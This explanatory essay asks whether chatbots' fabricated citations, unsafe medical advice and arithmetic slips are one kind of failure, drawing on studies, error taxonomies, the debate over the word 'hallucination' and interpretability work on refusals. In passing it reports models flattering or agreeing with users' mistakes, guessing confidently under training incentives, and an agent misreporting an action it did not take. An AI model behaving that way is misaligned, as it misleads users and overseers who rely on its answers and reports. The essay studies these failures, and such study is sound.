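# Fabricated citations, dangerous advice and wrong mathematics from chatbots: one kind of failure or several?

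## What makes a chatbot's answer wrong

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, programs that developers train on enormous amounts of text until they can continue a piece of writing plausibly. Much of what chatbots produce is correct, but their errors can look quite different from each other. A chatbot may cite a book, paper or court case that does not exist, give advice that could injure the person who follows it, or get a calculation or proof wrong.

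People often call all three errors "hallucinations". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for a plausible but false statement that a language model generates, while other writers use it for any wrong output. The broad definition covers all three errors automatically, so calling them hallucinations adds no information about them. The narrow definition, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, is better. It excludes some dangerous advice, because advice can injure someone without containing a false sentence.

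### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, give a rule of thumb of roughly 1,300 tokens to 1,000 English words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

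$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n)=\prod_{i} p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. No step in this process checks the text against a record of what is true.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. As OpenAI notes, this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model has to approximate the whole distribution of language from fluent examples. Pretraining produces a base model, which will complete "Her dissertation was entitled" with a title, whether or not the dissertation's title appeared in the training text.

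Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers, human ratings, or automatic grades, such as whether a sum is correct. Recent gains in ability come increasingly from this stage, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific assessment of the same name. Post-training removes many errors but can introduce others. Sharpton and colleagues trace sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, to this stage.

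A chatbot can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain by saying "I don't know" or refusing to answer. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Counting only correct answers ranks o4-mini slightly higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors. Telling a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

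Many current models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The model then predicts each new token from text that includes those steps, which breaks a long task into short ones. This helps with counting letters, for example. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted 1. In multiplication the gain can be large, but it varies between models. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 rose from 14.2% correct with minimal reasoning to 97.8% with maximal reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 20.6% to 42.2%.

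Finally, the chatbot may have help from outside the model. In retrieval, the system looks up documents while answering and adds them to the text that the model continues. In tool use more generally, the model writes a request, perhaps a short program, and other software carries it out. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that accuracy at adding two numbers fell well below 100% for nearly every model as the numbers got longer. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually computed the sum with a few lines of Python. Sharpton and colleagues warn against reading too much into this sort of success, because a model can still misread a source it has been given, and a program can run without errors and compute the wrong thing. On their account, tools change which failures occur and where checking is needed.

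### A specimen of each

On 9 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All three titles and years are wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. At least two of the universities are also wrong, since each answer named a different one.

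It seems fairer to call each answer a fabricated citation, a reference to something that does not exist, than a misattributed citation, which refers to a real source but gets the details wrong. Kalai did write a dissertation, but so much of each reference is wrong that a librarian looking for "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" would find no such thesis by Kalai. The border between the two categories is still blurry.

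*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK decided what to do in scripted medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. Three doctors had agreed beforehand on the right course of action in each scenario. One scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency care. A participant told the chatbot about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. The reply, printed in full in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), raised the possibility of a migraine or tension headache and advised, "Try resting in a dark, quiet room, stay hydrated". Another participant with the same scenario wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and was correctly told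 to go to the emergency room.

The first reply contains no obviously false sentence. The symptoms might be a migraine, and the reply ended by recommending a professional if things got worse. But it didn't tell the participant to go to hospital immediately, so it is mainly an error of omission, a failure to recommend something whose absence causes harm. (An error of commission would be recommending something harmful.) Nobody was hurt, because the participants were playing a role. OpenAI told reporters that it had since retired the model, GPT-4o, and that its successors do much better.

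*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how such models work, describes a model that multiplied 299 by 89 and got 26,911, one digit off the correct answer of 26,611. The same model got this and two similar products right when it was given a worked example and a list of the small skills involved. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, note that language models have produced a proof for Navier–Stokes, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but are still unreliable at arithmetic without tools.

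All three examples come from models without a search engine or a calculator, tools that many people's chatbots now have. They show what each error looks like but are little evidence of how often it happens today.

### Wrong by which standard

Whether a cited source exists doesn't depend on who is asking or why, and a complete enough catalogue would settle it. Deciding whether a real source supports the claim attached to it takes reading and some judgement, but the existence of Kalai's supposed Harvard thesis is not a matter of judgement.

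A mathematical result either follows or does not, and here too it doesn't matter who asks, since 299 × 89 is 26,611 for everybody. Mathematics is peculiar in that being close doesn't make an answer any less wrong. Bolton and colleagues ran several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems and found that the wrong answers of one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, missed by only 1.1% on average. The example above misses by about the same proportion. That might do for someone estimating a bill, but it is wrong as a product, and its closeness makes the error harder to notice. Somebody who checks 299 × 89 by rounding to 300 × 90 gets 27,000, which is closer to the wrong answer than to the right one.

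Advice is different, because its quality depends on what happens to the particular person who acts on it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) define advice as safe to the degree that acting on it spares the particular user, given their circumstances and vulnerabilities, from financial, psychological or physical harm. They collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another AI model score each answer on a seven-point scale, once without information about the user and once with a profile. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers dropped from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the scoring model had the profile.

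Those profiles were invented, but the effect also appears with real people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, obtained complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Among health conversations that looked low-risk in isolation, about one in four became high-risk once the judge was given what the user had disclosed earlier. Fasting and heavy lifting, for example, are fine for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or recent surgery. With that context, between 5.6% and 9.9% of the conversations that had looked risky were rated acceptable for the user. The judge was again an AI model. It rated risk, and nobody followed up to see who got hurt, so the one-in-four figure estimates exposure to harm. It still seems strong enough evidence that what counts as a wrong answer depends on who is asking.

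In the headache case, the participant who got the bad advice never typed the word "suddenly". One could argue that the reply was reasonable given the message and that the message was at fault, a defense that isn't available for the answer 26,911. But Andrew Bean, the experiment's lead author, told reporters that people should not have to compose the perfect question and that a chatbot ought to ask follow-up questions, as a doctor does. The reply was wrong if judged by its outcome, whoever was to blame, but arguably reasonable as a response to what the participant typed.

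### Five tests of sameness

Whether these are one kind of failure or several depends on which of at least five meanings of "same kind" we use.

1. The errors have the same cause. In a trivial sense they must, since every answer comes out of the same token-by-token loop, and so does every correct answer. A useful shared cause has to be something that makes errors more likely, so that changing it would change the rate of all three. No rule predicts the title of a stranger's dissertation, whereas a rule fixes every product exactly, so a common cause is far from obvious, although Kalai and colleagues do have a formal theory that covers both.

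2. They fail the same standard of correctness. On the evidence so far, "false" fits the invented title and the wrong product, and it fits the headache reply badly.

3. People can catch them in the same way. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B works out 62 × 79 by long multiplication, gets both partial products right (558 and 4,340), and then adds them to 4,858 when the sum is 4,898. Everything a reader needs to find that mistake is on the page. Nothing in the words "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" gives the invention away, so the reader has to go to a catalogue. For the headache, the missing facts are in the patient.

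4. The same remedy works on all of them. A search engine could supply the true title and a calculator the true product. Neither can supply a symptom that the user has not mentioned. A habit of abstaining or asking questions might conceivably help with all three, though probably not equally.

5. They do the same kind of harm. It is tempting to assign embarrassment to false citations and injury to bad advice, but harm follows the use of an answer at least as much as its type. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version of their argument, observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym costs less than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Sharpton and colleagues point out that errors in biomedical research can pass through systematic reviews and clinical guidelines into patient care, and an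 invented reference could travel by that route.

The tests can disagree, and for practical purposes that may be fine. An ambulance service can treat a crash on ice and a crash with a drunk driver as the same sort of event, but the people who salt the roads can't. Similarly, a developer deciding what to change in training needs to group failures by cause, and would learn little from grouping them by harm. Sharpton and colleagues want to help scientists decide what to check in limited time, so they sort a model's outputs by how easily someone can verify them, how expert the researcher is, and how serious a mistake would be. They don't need to know why the mistake occurred to do this. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients would want yet another grouping. The question of whether these failures are one kind or several may well have a different answer for each of them.

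## How researchers and standards bodies classify chatbot errors

Researchers began sorting chatbot errors into categories soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures*, Borji (2023) grouped examples, mostly from Twitter, under eleven headings: reasoning, logic, mathematics and arithmetic, factual errors, bias, humour, coding, spelling and grammar, self-awareness, ethics, and one for everything else. Borji called the choice of headings arbitrary and warned that one failure could fit several.

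Borji uses "hallucination" in this list as another name for a factual error. Wrong arithmetic has its own heading. In the examples there, ChatGPT multiplies 16, 38, 42, 22, 20 and 19 and gets 164,079,320 instead of 213,480,960, and it denies that 103 is prime because it claims that 3 and 101 divide it. An invented reference would presumably go under factual errors. Dangerous advice has no obvious place. Borji mentions first aid only in passing, as a subject on which people need dependable answers, and the ethics heading mostly covers requests that a chatbot should perhaps refuse, such as how to hotwire a car. Chatbots no longer make most of these particular mistakes, but later schemes still differ in where they place the three kinds of error.

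### Other ways of being wrong

Invented quotations are similar to invented references, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists bogus quotes next to bogus court decisions. The two need separate checks, because a lawyer who confirms that a case exists still hasn't confirmed that the judge wrote the quoted sentence.

Outdated facts are claims that used to be true. A model's training text ends at some date, so without retrieval the model may keep naming an officeholder who has since left. Cossio calls the wider group "temporal disorientation" and, citing earlier work, puts it at 12% of hallucination cases. Cossio's example is an odd choice, because it is a model saying that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. That was never true, so the error seems to be an ordinary falsehood that includes a date.

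Some answers are wrong only in relation to what the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a news article in which a company misses its revenue forecast and a summary in which the company beats it. In another, a user places the country of Freedonia on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. A retrieved document explains that Freedonia is fictional and comes from a Marx Brothers film, but the chatbot answers "Freedstadt" and adds a population of two million. This is one form of agreeing with a user's mistake. Borji's archive has a real case, in which someone asked for an essay about a blue wolf that scientists had discovered, and ChatGPT gave the animal's weight and described its pigments.

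An answer can also contradict itself. In one of Borji's dialogues, ChatGPT denies that Jupiter is denser than Saturn, then gives their densities as 1.33 and 0.69 grams per cubic centimetre. When the user points out the conflict, ChatGPT withdraws a nearly correct comparison and leaves the wrong one uncorrected.

Miscounting and faulty code are closer to wrong mathematics. Borji asked where the "o" is in "strengths", which has no "o", and ChatGPT placed it sixth, between the "e" and the "n". Borji also asked for a program that makes up a total from coins worth 1 and 2 units while keeping the numbers of the two coins as close as possible. For a total of 100, the best answer is 34 ones and 33 twos. ChatGPT's program gives 50 twos and no ones, without an error message.

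Finally, a chatbot that operates other software can take wrong actions. Liu and colleagues describe one that is told to click "Submit" on a payment form and reports that it is doing so, although the form's only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

### Against the source or against the world

The oldest classification divides these errors by what the answer conflicts with. Liu and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. The standard terms in that work became "intrinsic hallucination", for a statement that contradicts the source, and "extrinsic hallucination", for one that nobody can verify from it.

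Because chatbots often have no source document to contradict, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed another pair of terms in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A factuality hallucination is a claim that conflicts with facts about the world or can't be verified against them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied text, or the answer's own earlier statements. Their example of a fabricated fact is the "Parisian tiger", an animal that supposedly went extinct because the Eiffel Tower was built. An invented reference would also be a factuality hallucination. In one of their faithfulness examples, a chatbot is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and instead replies, in English, that the capital is Paris. The reply is true, so it isn't a hallucination in the narrow sense of a plausible falsehood.

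Researchers put wrong mathematics in more than one category. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and gets x = 3. They call this a logical inconsistency and class it as a faithfulness error, because the last line does not follow from the one before. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) sorts errors in mathematical reasoning into six types. Three are intrinsic, meaning that the problem and the steps so far are enough to expose the mistake. These are conflicts with the context, with the instructions, or with earlier steps. The other three are extrinsic, and they are factual inconsistency, fabrication and calculation error. Li, Luo and Du count calculation error as extrinsic because they hold that exposing it takes outside information or a tool.

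Both placements are defensible, which suggests that arithmetic fits this division badly. Readers can tell that 8 ÷ 2 is 4 without looking it up, but the problem does not state it. The two pairs of terms also differ slightly, although Cossio notes that faithfulness errors and intrinsic errors largely overlap. The "extrinsic" errors counted in one paper may therefore include wrong sums that are categorized differently in another.

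Li and colleagues found a practical use for their finer types. They trained six small error detectors, one for each type, and used them together to pick the best of 64 solutions that a Llama model had written to each problem. On a set of grade-school word problems, the chosen solution was right 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a single detector trained on the same data with only right-or-wrong labels. On a harder set, the figures were 57% and 54%. In a separate test on artificially inserted errors, two general chatbots were better than the small detectors at spotting false facts and fabrications but worse on the other four types. Li and colleagues attribute this to the chatbots' size and greater factual knowledge. The gains are modest and the models are now old, but the results are some evidence that different errors take different skills to catch, even within mathematics.

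### Where harm fits

Schemes that classify errors by whether a statement is true have trouble with dangerous advice. Cossio deals with this by counting "ethical violations", which cover harmful, defamatory and legally incorrect content, as a type of hallucination, and reports that they make up 6% of cases in some analyses. The examples include a false claim that a mayor had gone to prison for bribery, when the mayor was the whistleblower, and wrong information about refunds that a chatbot gave an airline customer.

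Cossio's category of ethical violations covers false statements that hurt somebody. It is defined by a consequence, while most of the other categories are defined by a kind of mistake, so one error can fit two categories. Cossio lists nonexistent court cases as both fabricated information and an ethical violation. Wrong arithmetic goes under logical inconsistency, where Huang and colleagues also put it. The headache reply, which advised rest when the scenario required an ambulance, is still hard to place because it contained no clearly false sentence.

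*Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024), a study of language models in legal practice, distinguishes harmful output from hallucination. According to Mik, harmful output is usually accurate; instructions for breaking into a computer network, for example, are dangerous because they work. Mik grants that falsehoods can do as much damage, as when someone acts on incorrect legal advice, but points out that the safeguards are different. A model may refuse to give a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo" and still produce a list of nonexistent court cases.

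This line is clear for hacking instructions and invented cases, but much less clear for advice. Mik herself notes that the date of a judgment has one right answer, while a legal problem may have several defensible ones, in which case whether a reply is a hallucination depends on the expertise and opinion of the person assessing it. The least competent users will also detect the fewest errors. Much medical and financial advice presumably raises the same difficulty.

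Lists of AI risks from outside the hallucination literature also generally separate falsehood from harm. The *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024, lists twelve risks. One is "confabulation", which covers confidently stated falsehoods, including made-up citations and faulty reasoning offered in support of an answer. Dangerous, violent or hateful content is a separate risk. The hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, includes specialised advice in areas such as health, law and finance but has no entry for factual accuracy, so an invented citation or a wrong calculation would not count as a hazard in itself. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from many published frameworks, has separate categories for false or misleading information, lack of capability, and overreliance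 and unsafe use. A wrong calculation could fall under either of the first two, while the case of a patient who follows bad advice falls at least partly under the third.

### Attempts at one formal definition

Liu and colleagues think most of this disagreement comes from unstated assumptions. In their example, a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge would call it correct.

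Their remedy is to make the evaluator choose a standard of truth first. The evaluator specifies a reference world W, which can be a document, a database, a chess position or a set of clinical guidelines. A view function V selects the part of that world that bears on the input, including what the model can see. A conflict policy P says which source wins when two disagree. A truth function T then labels each claim as true, false or unknown. If C(y) is the set of claims in the model's output y to an input x, the output is a hallucination exactly when at least one claim is false:

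$$\exists\, c \in C(y):\; T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

This single formula covers both contradictions of a document and errors about the world, and it works well for two of the three errors. The claim that Kalai wrote a Harvard thesis called "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" is false when W is a library catalogue, and the claim that 299 × 89 is 26,911 is false when W is the rules of arithmetic.

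The headache reply mostly falls outside Liu and colleagues' definition. Its statement that the cause might be a migraine is not false, and "try resting" is an instruction, not a claim. An evaluator could take clinical guidelines as W and read the instruction as implying that resting at home is safe enough, which would be false. But Liu and colleagues leave the extraction of claims to whoever designs the test, so their definition doesn't settle whether the reply fits it.

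Their proposal also contains a tension. They distinguish a wrong picture of the world from a bad plan based on a right picture, and both from incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. Only the first is supposed to be hallucination. Their formula, however, depends only on the claims in the output, so it counts a confident wrong guess as hallucination whatever the cause. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture could hallucinate by being overconfident. This matters because the best-known explanation of hallucination, by Kalai and colleagues, is largely about incentives to guess.

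Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, put warrant where Liu and colleagues put truth. For a user in situation h, they compare the propositions that the user takes from the model's output with those that a well-informed person could draw from reliable content. The model hallucinates when the first set is not contained in the second:

$$P_{\mathrm{AI}}(h)\nsubseteq P_{\mathrm{human}}(h)$$

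A correct guess at a stranger's birthday is then a hallucination, but a false claim supported by reliable sources is not. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also counts some correct answers as hallucinations because the reasoning behind them was faulty.

The broadest definition, which Cossio adopts from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*, assumes a function f that gives the only correct output for every input. A model h hallucinates if h(s) differs from f(s) for some input s, however much training the model has had. One can then prove that for any computable list of models, there is an f for which every model on the list hallucinates. If the models and the inputs are both numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can choose f so that the correct output for input i differs from the outputs that models 1 to i give. Model 5 is then wrong on input 5 and every later input, and each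 of the other models is likewise wrong from its own number onward.

The proof is sound, but it shows less than the word "hallucination" suggests. Its correct answers are defined solely so that the listed models get some wrong, and "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer. It therefore proves that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that a model must state falsehoods, because a model could abstain.

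### "Hallucination", "confabulation" or "bullshit"

People who agree about what goes wrong still argue about what to call it. A common complaint about "hallucination" is that it implies perception. Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023) argue in *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* that a hallucination is a false sense impression and that a language model has no sense impressions. The linguist Emily Bender objects on the same ground. Mik adds that it is usually obvious when a person is hallucinating, whereas a chatbot's false answer tends to look relevant and informative. Mik also complains that the word is better marketing than an admission that the product gets facts wrong.

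NIST chose the term "confabulation", which comes from psychiatry, where it means sincerely reporting memories of things that did not happen. Like "hallucination", it implies no intent to deceive, but it does not suggest perception. The term suits an invented dissertation title rather well but seems strained for a slip in long multiplication. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject it along with the other two names because they think none of the three helps anyone better understand a chatbot's factual mistakes.

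Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Language models produce likely continuations of a text in order to resemble human writing. They argue that lying and hallucinating both involve some concern with the truth and that the models have none, so neither word fits. They distinguish soft bullshit, which needs only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also needs an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. Whether it also produces the hard kind depends on whether one is willing to say that a program has intentions, perhaps because of how its makers designed it.

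As Hicks and colleagues use it, the word "bullshit" covers every chatbot output, so it can't separate wrong answers from right ones, let alone invented citations from wrong sums. Frankfurt wrote that bullshit need not be false (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*), and Hicks and colleagues accept this. They allow that true sentences may be likelier continuations than false ones, which could make a chatbot more accurate than chance without giving it any intention to convey truths (quoted in Willison 2024). On their account, 26,611 is as much bullshit as 26,911 if the same process produced both.

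Hicks and colleagues want to correct what policymakers and the public believe the technology is for, not to sort its errors. A similar article, Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, argues that nothing in the modelling ensures that outputs depict the world accurately. That warning is useful to a person deciding whether to trust an unchecked answer.

Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that it is a category mistake to describe something that cannot care as indifferent. Hicks and colleagues could answer that soft bullshit requires only an absence of concern, which a program certainly has. But a pocket calculator has no concern for truth either, and nobody calls its output bullshit. The difference seems to be that engineers built the calculator to be right. If that is what matters, the label should depend on how far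 training and tools push a given kind of output towards truth, which varies. Developers can grade sums automatically in post-training far more easily than they can grade whether advice suits a stranger. A revised argument might sort outputs by degree, but Hicks and colleagues apply the word to the activity of language models as a whole.

Another option is to define bullshit by the quality of the output. In a talk on the debate, Wyatt develops such a proposal from a criticism by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025). This definition could distinguish 26,611 from 26,911, but it would first need a standard of quality, which raises again the question the taxonomies were trying to answer.

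### One word or several

The best argument for using a single word for all these errors is that users often cannot tell what kind of error an answer contains, or that it contains one. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sorts conversations by whether the user reacted to a failure, and treats the failures that nobody catches as the most dangerous. A user can thank the chatbot for an invented thesis, a multiplication error or bad advice about a headache. One familiar warning might protect people better than a taxonomy that few of them will read.

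Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, groups the errors together for a different reason. They come from systems with no intent to deceive, so remedies for human misinformation, which often assume a communicator with motives, may not work on them. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Liu and colleagues add that the word "hallucination" is too well established to abolish, and that without a shared definition nobody can say what a 40% reduction in hallucinations measures.

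One study gives some reason to doubt that one warning about chatbot errors is enough. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) worked with scientists who judged a chatbot's answers to questions about papers they had written. From 68 questions and answers, the researchers derived 20 error patterns in seven categories, including fabricated citations and invented technical terms. They then tried the list on ten more scientists, who noticed incorrect and incomplete answers without help. The list appeared to help them find subtler hallucinations and citation errors that they had overlooked. Having names for more kinds of error seems to make some errors easier to see, though this was a small group with expert knowledge and time to look.

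The other main reason for using several words is that different types of error may need different remedies. Cossio doubts that any one remedy will work for every type. Liu and colleagues reply that a unified definition helps explain why. Retrieval, they say, helps greatly when the relevant world is a collection of documents but barely helps when it is the state of a running program. This is a good explanation, but it depends on distinguishing the kinds of world that an error can concern, which is much of what people who want several words are asking for. Kalai and Vempala go further and divide facts by whether a rule predicts them, which is a division by cause.

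Dangerous advice is the hardest error to classify as "hallucination". If the word means a plausible falsehood, a company could halve its hallucination rate without changing the headache reply. Broadening it to cover any inadequate answer would include the reply, but the rate would then combine invented theses with unsuitable advice, and a change in it would be hard to interpret. *HAD* (2025), a scheme with eleven types of hallucination, comes closest to a compromise because it counts some omissions. But it counts only omissions of details in the text supplied to the model, and the headache patient's message did not mention that the pain had come on suddenly, so this category would not cover the reply.

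## How chatbots invent citations

A paper in the 2025 proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, cites "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback", an article attributed to Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black. The reference gives a real journal, a volume number and the pages 1 to 15, but the article does not exist. The link attached to its title leads to a different paper, about processing text without tokens. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) print the reference as an example in *HalluCitation Matters*. They warn that nobody can be sure a chatbot produced any given reference of this kind, because authors also copy errors from search engines and reference managers. Still, this one looks very much like a language model's output, and each part of it is easy to explain.

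### From a request to a reference

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a paper on conversational software in language teaching. The training text contained many reference lists, so the model reproduces the format of names, year, title, journal, volume and pages almost without error. Some surnames are more likely than others because they often appeared near words like "dialogue" and "language". Once the model has produced a name, that name and the topic make certain title words more likely. The title then makes certain journals more likely, and the journal determines which volume numbers are plausible. Each token can be a sensible prediction from the ones before it, but the program never checks whether the paper exists.

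Suppose a topic has 20 likely lead authors, 50 likely titles, 10 likely journals and 5 likely years. These combine into 50,000 well-formed references. If 200 of them match real papers, a model that chose each part separately would produce a real one about once in 250 attempts. Actual models do much better because each part depends on the earlier parts. The first few words of the title nearly determine the rest for a famous paper, but they determine very little for an obscure one.

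Legal citations are at least as regular as academic ones. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin, who tracks these errors in court, explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations and arguments always have the same format, so a model can follow the template and produce a fake. The template is still visible in some fakes. One reference that Sakai and colleagues found has an identification number ending in 12345, and another includes the words "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024", as if the writer were guessing where the paper would be published.

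How much a model can recall depends on how often its training text mentioned the paper. Developers rarely publish that text, so Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, used citation counts as a stand-in. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 real papers and asked who wrote each one. For every answer they counted the correct names (M), the wrong names (H) and the true authors that the model left out (U), and computed an error rate:

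$$\frac{H+U}{M+H+U}$$

If a paper has three authors and the model gives two names, one of them right, the error rate is 3/4. For papers with no more than two citations, the average error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. Each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of error by about a third. Obscure papers are also the norm, since the median paper in the pool sampled, which held 1.92 million, had seven citations.

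The prompt required a list of names and gave the models no way to decline. The figures therefore measure how often these models are wrong when they have to answer. Chatbots probably volunteer false names less often in ordinary use. The models also listed too many names. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o chose between the true list of authors and three false ones from the same field. Even for the least cited papers, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the information is stored in the model, which fails to retrieve it. This may be too generous, because accuracy dropped when they put a real collaborator of the first author into the false lists, though it stayed far above chance. Part of the original success seems to have come from learned associations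 between researchers rather than memory of the particular paper. Such associations also make invented references convincing.

### The check on unfamiliar names

A chatbot could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer, and sometimes it does. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, declines to answer. They studied how features inside the model strengthen or weaken one another. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a sport or a type of name.

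Outside the chat format, the model behaves much like a base model. When the researchers gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using an unknown name, it continued with "Pickleball". When asked the same question as an assistant, it apologised and reported no definitive record of such a sports figure. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever the text is a conversation with an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it. The name Michael Jordan activates the familiar-name features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers boosted the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random, such as chess.

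This arrangement can fail on requests for citations because the check depends on whether a name is familiar, which does not guarantee that the model can recall anything the person wrote. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, who is famous in the field, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a celebrated paper that Karpathy did not write. Karpathy's name activated several familiar-name features, more weakly than Jordan's did but strongly enough to hold down the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features far enough, the model declined this question too.

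This is good evidence for part of the mechanism, though probably not all of it. It comes from a handful of prompts in a model that is now old. The researchers had to push the features far beyond their natural range, and activating the unfamiliar-name features failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan. But an earlier study of other models, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. It found internal directions that track whether a model can recall facts about something. Adjusting them could make a model refuse questions about things it knew or make up attributes of things it did not. The researchers found these directions in a base model, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chatbot built from it, so post-training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

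Zhong and colleagues found something similar for papers. They examined the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2, at the last token before the answer. A linear formula applied to this activity accounted for about 60% of the variation in papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for a formula that had only the title. Suppressing the citation-count signal caused more errors on papers the models otherwise got right. So a model already contains information about how well known a paper is before it writes the first author's name, and that information could in principle lead it to decline to answer.

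One might expect from all this that inventions are commonest in the middle. For a complete unknown the check works and the chatbot declines, and for a very famous paper the model simply remembers. The risky request is for something by a well-known person, or on a well-known subject, where the model has plenty of associations and no particular paper. Nobody in these studies tested this directly, and Zhong's forced answers could not have shown it. (Whether rarity in the training text also predicts the errors statistically is the subject of Kalai and colleagues' theory.)

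### How often models do it

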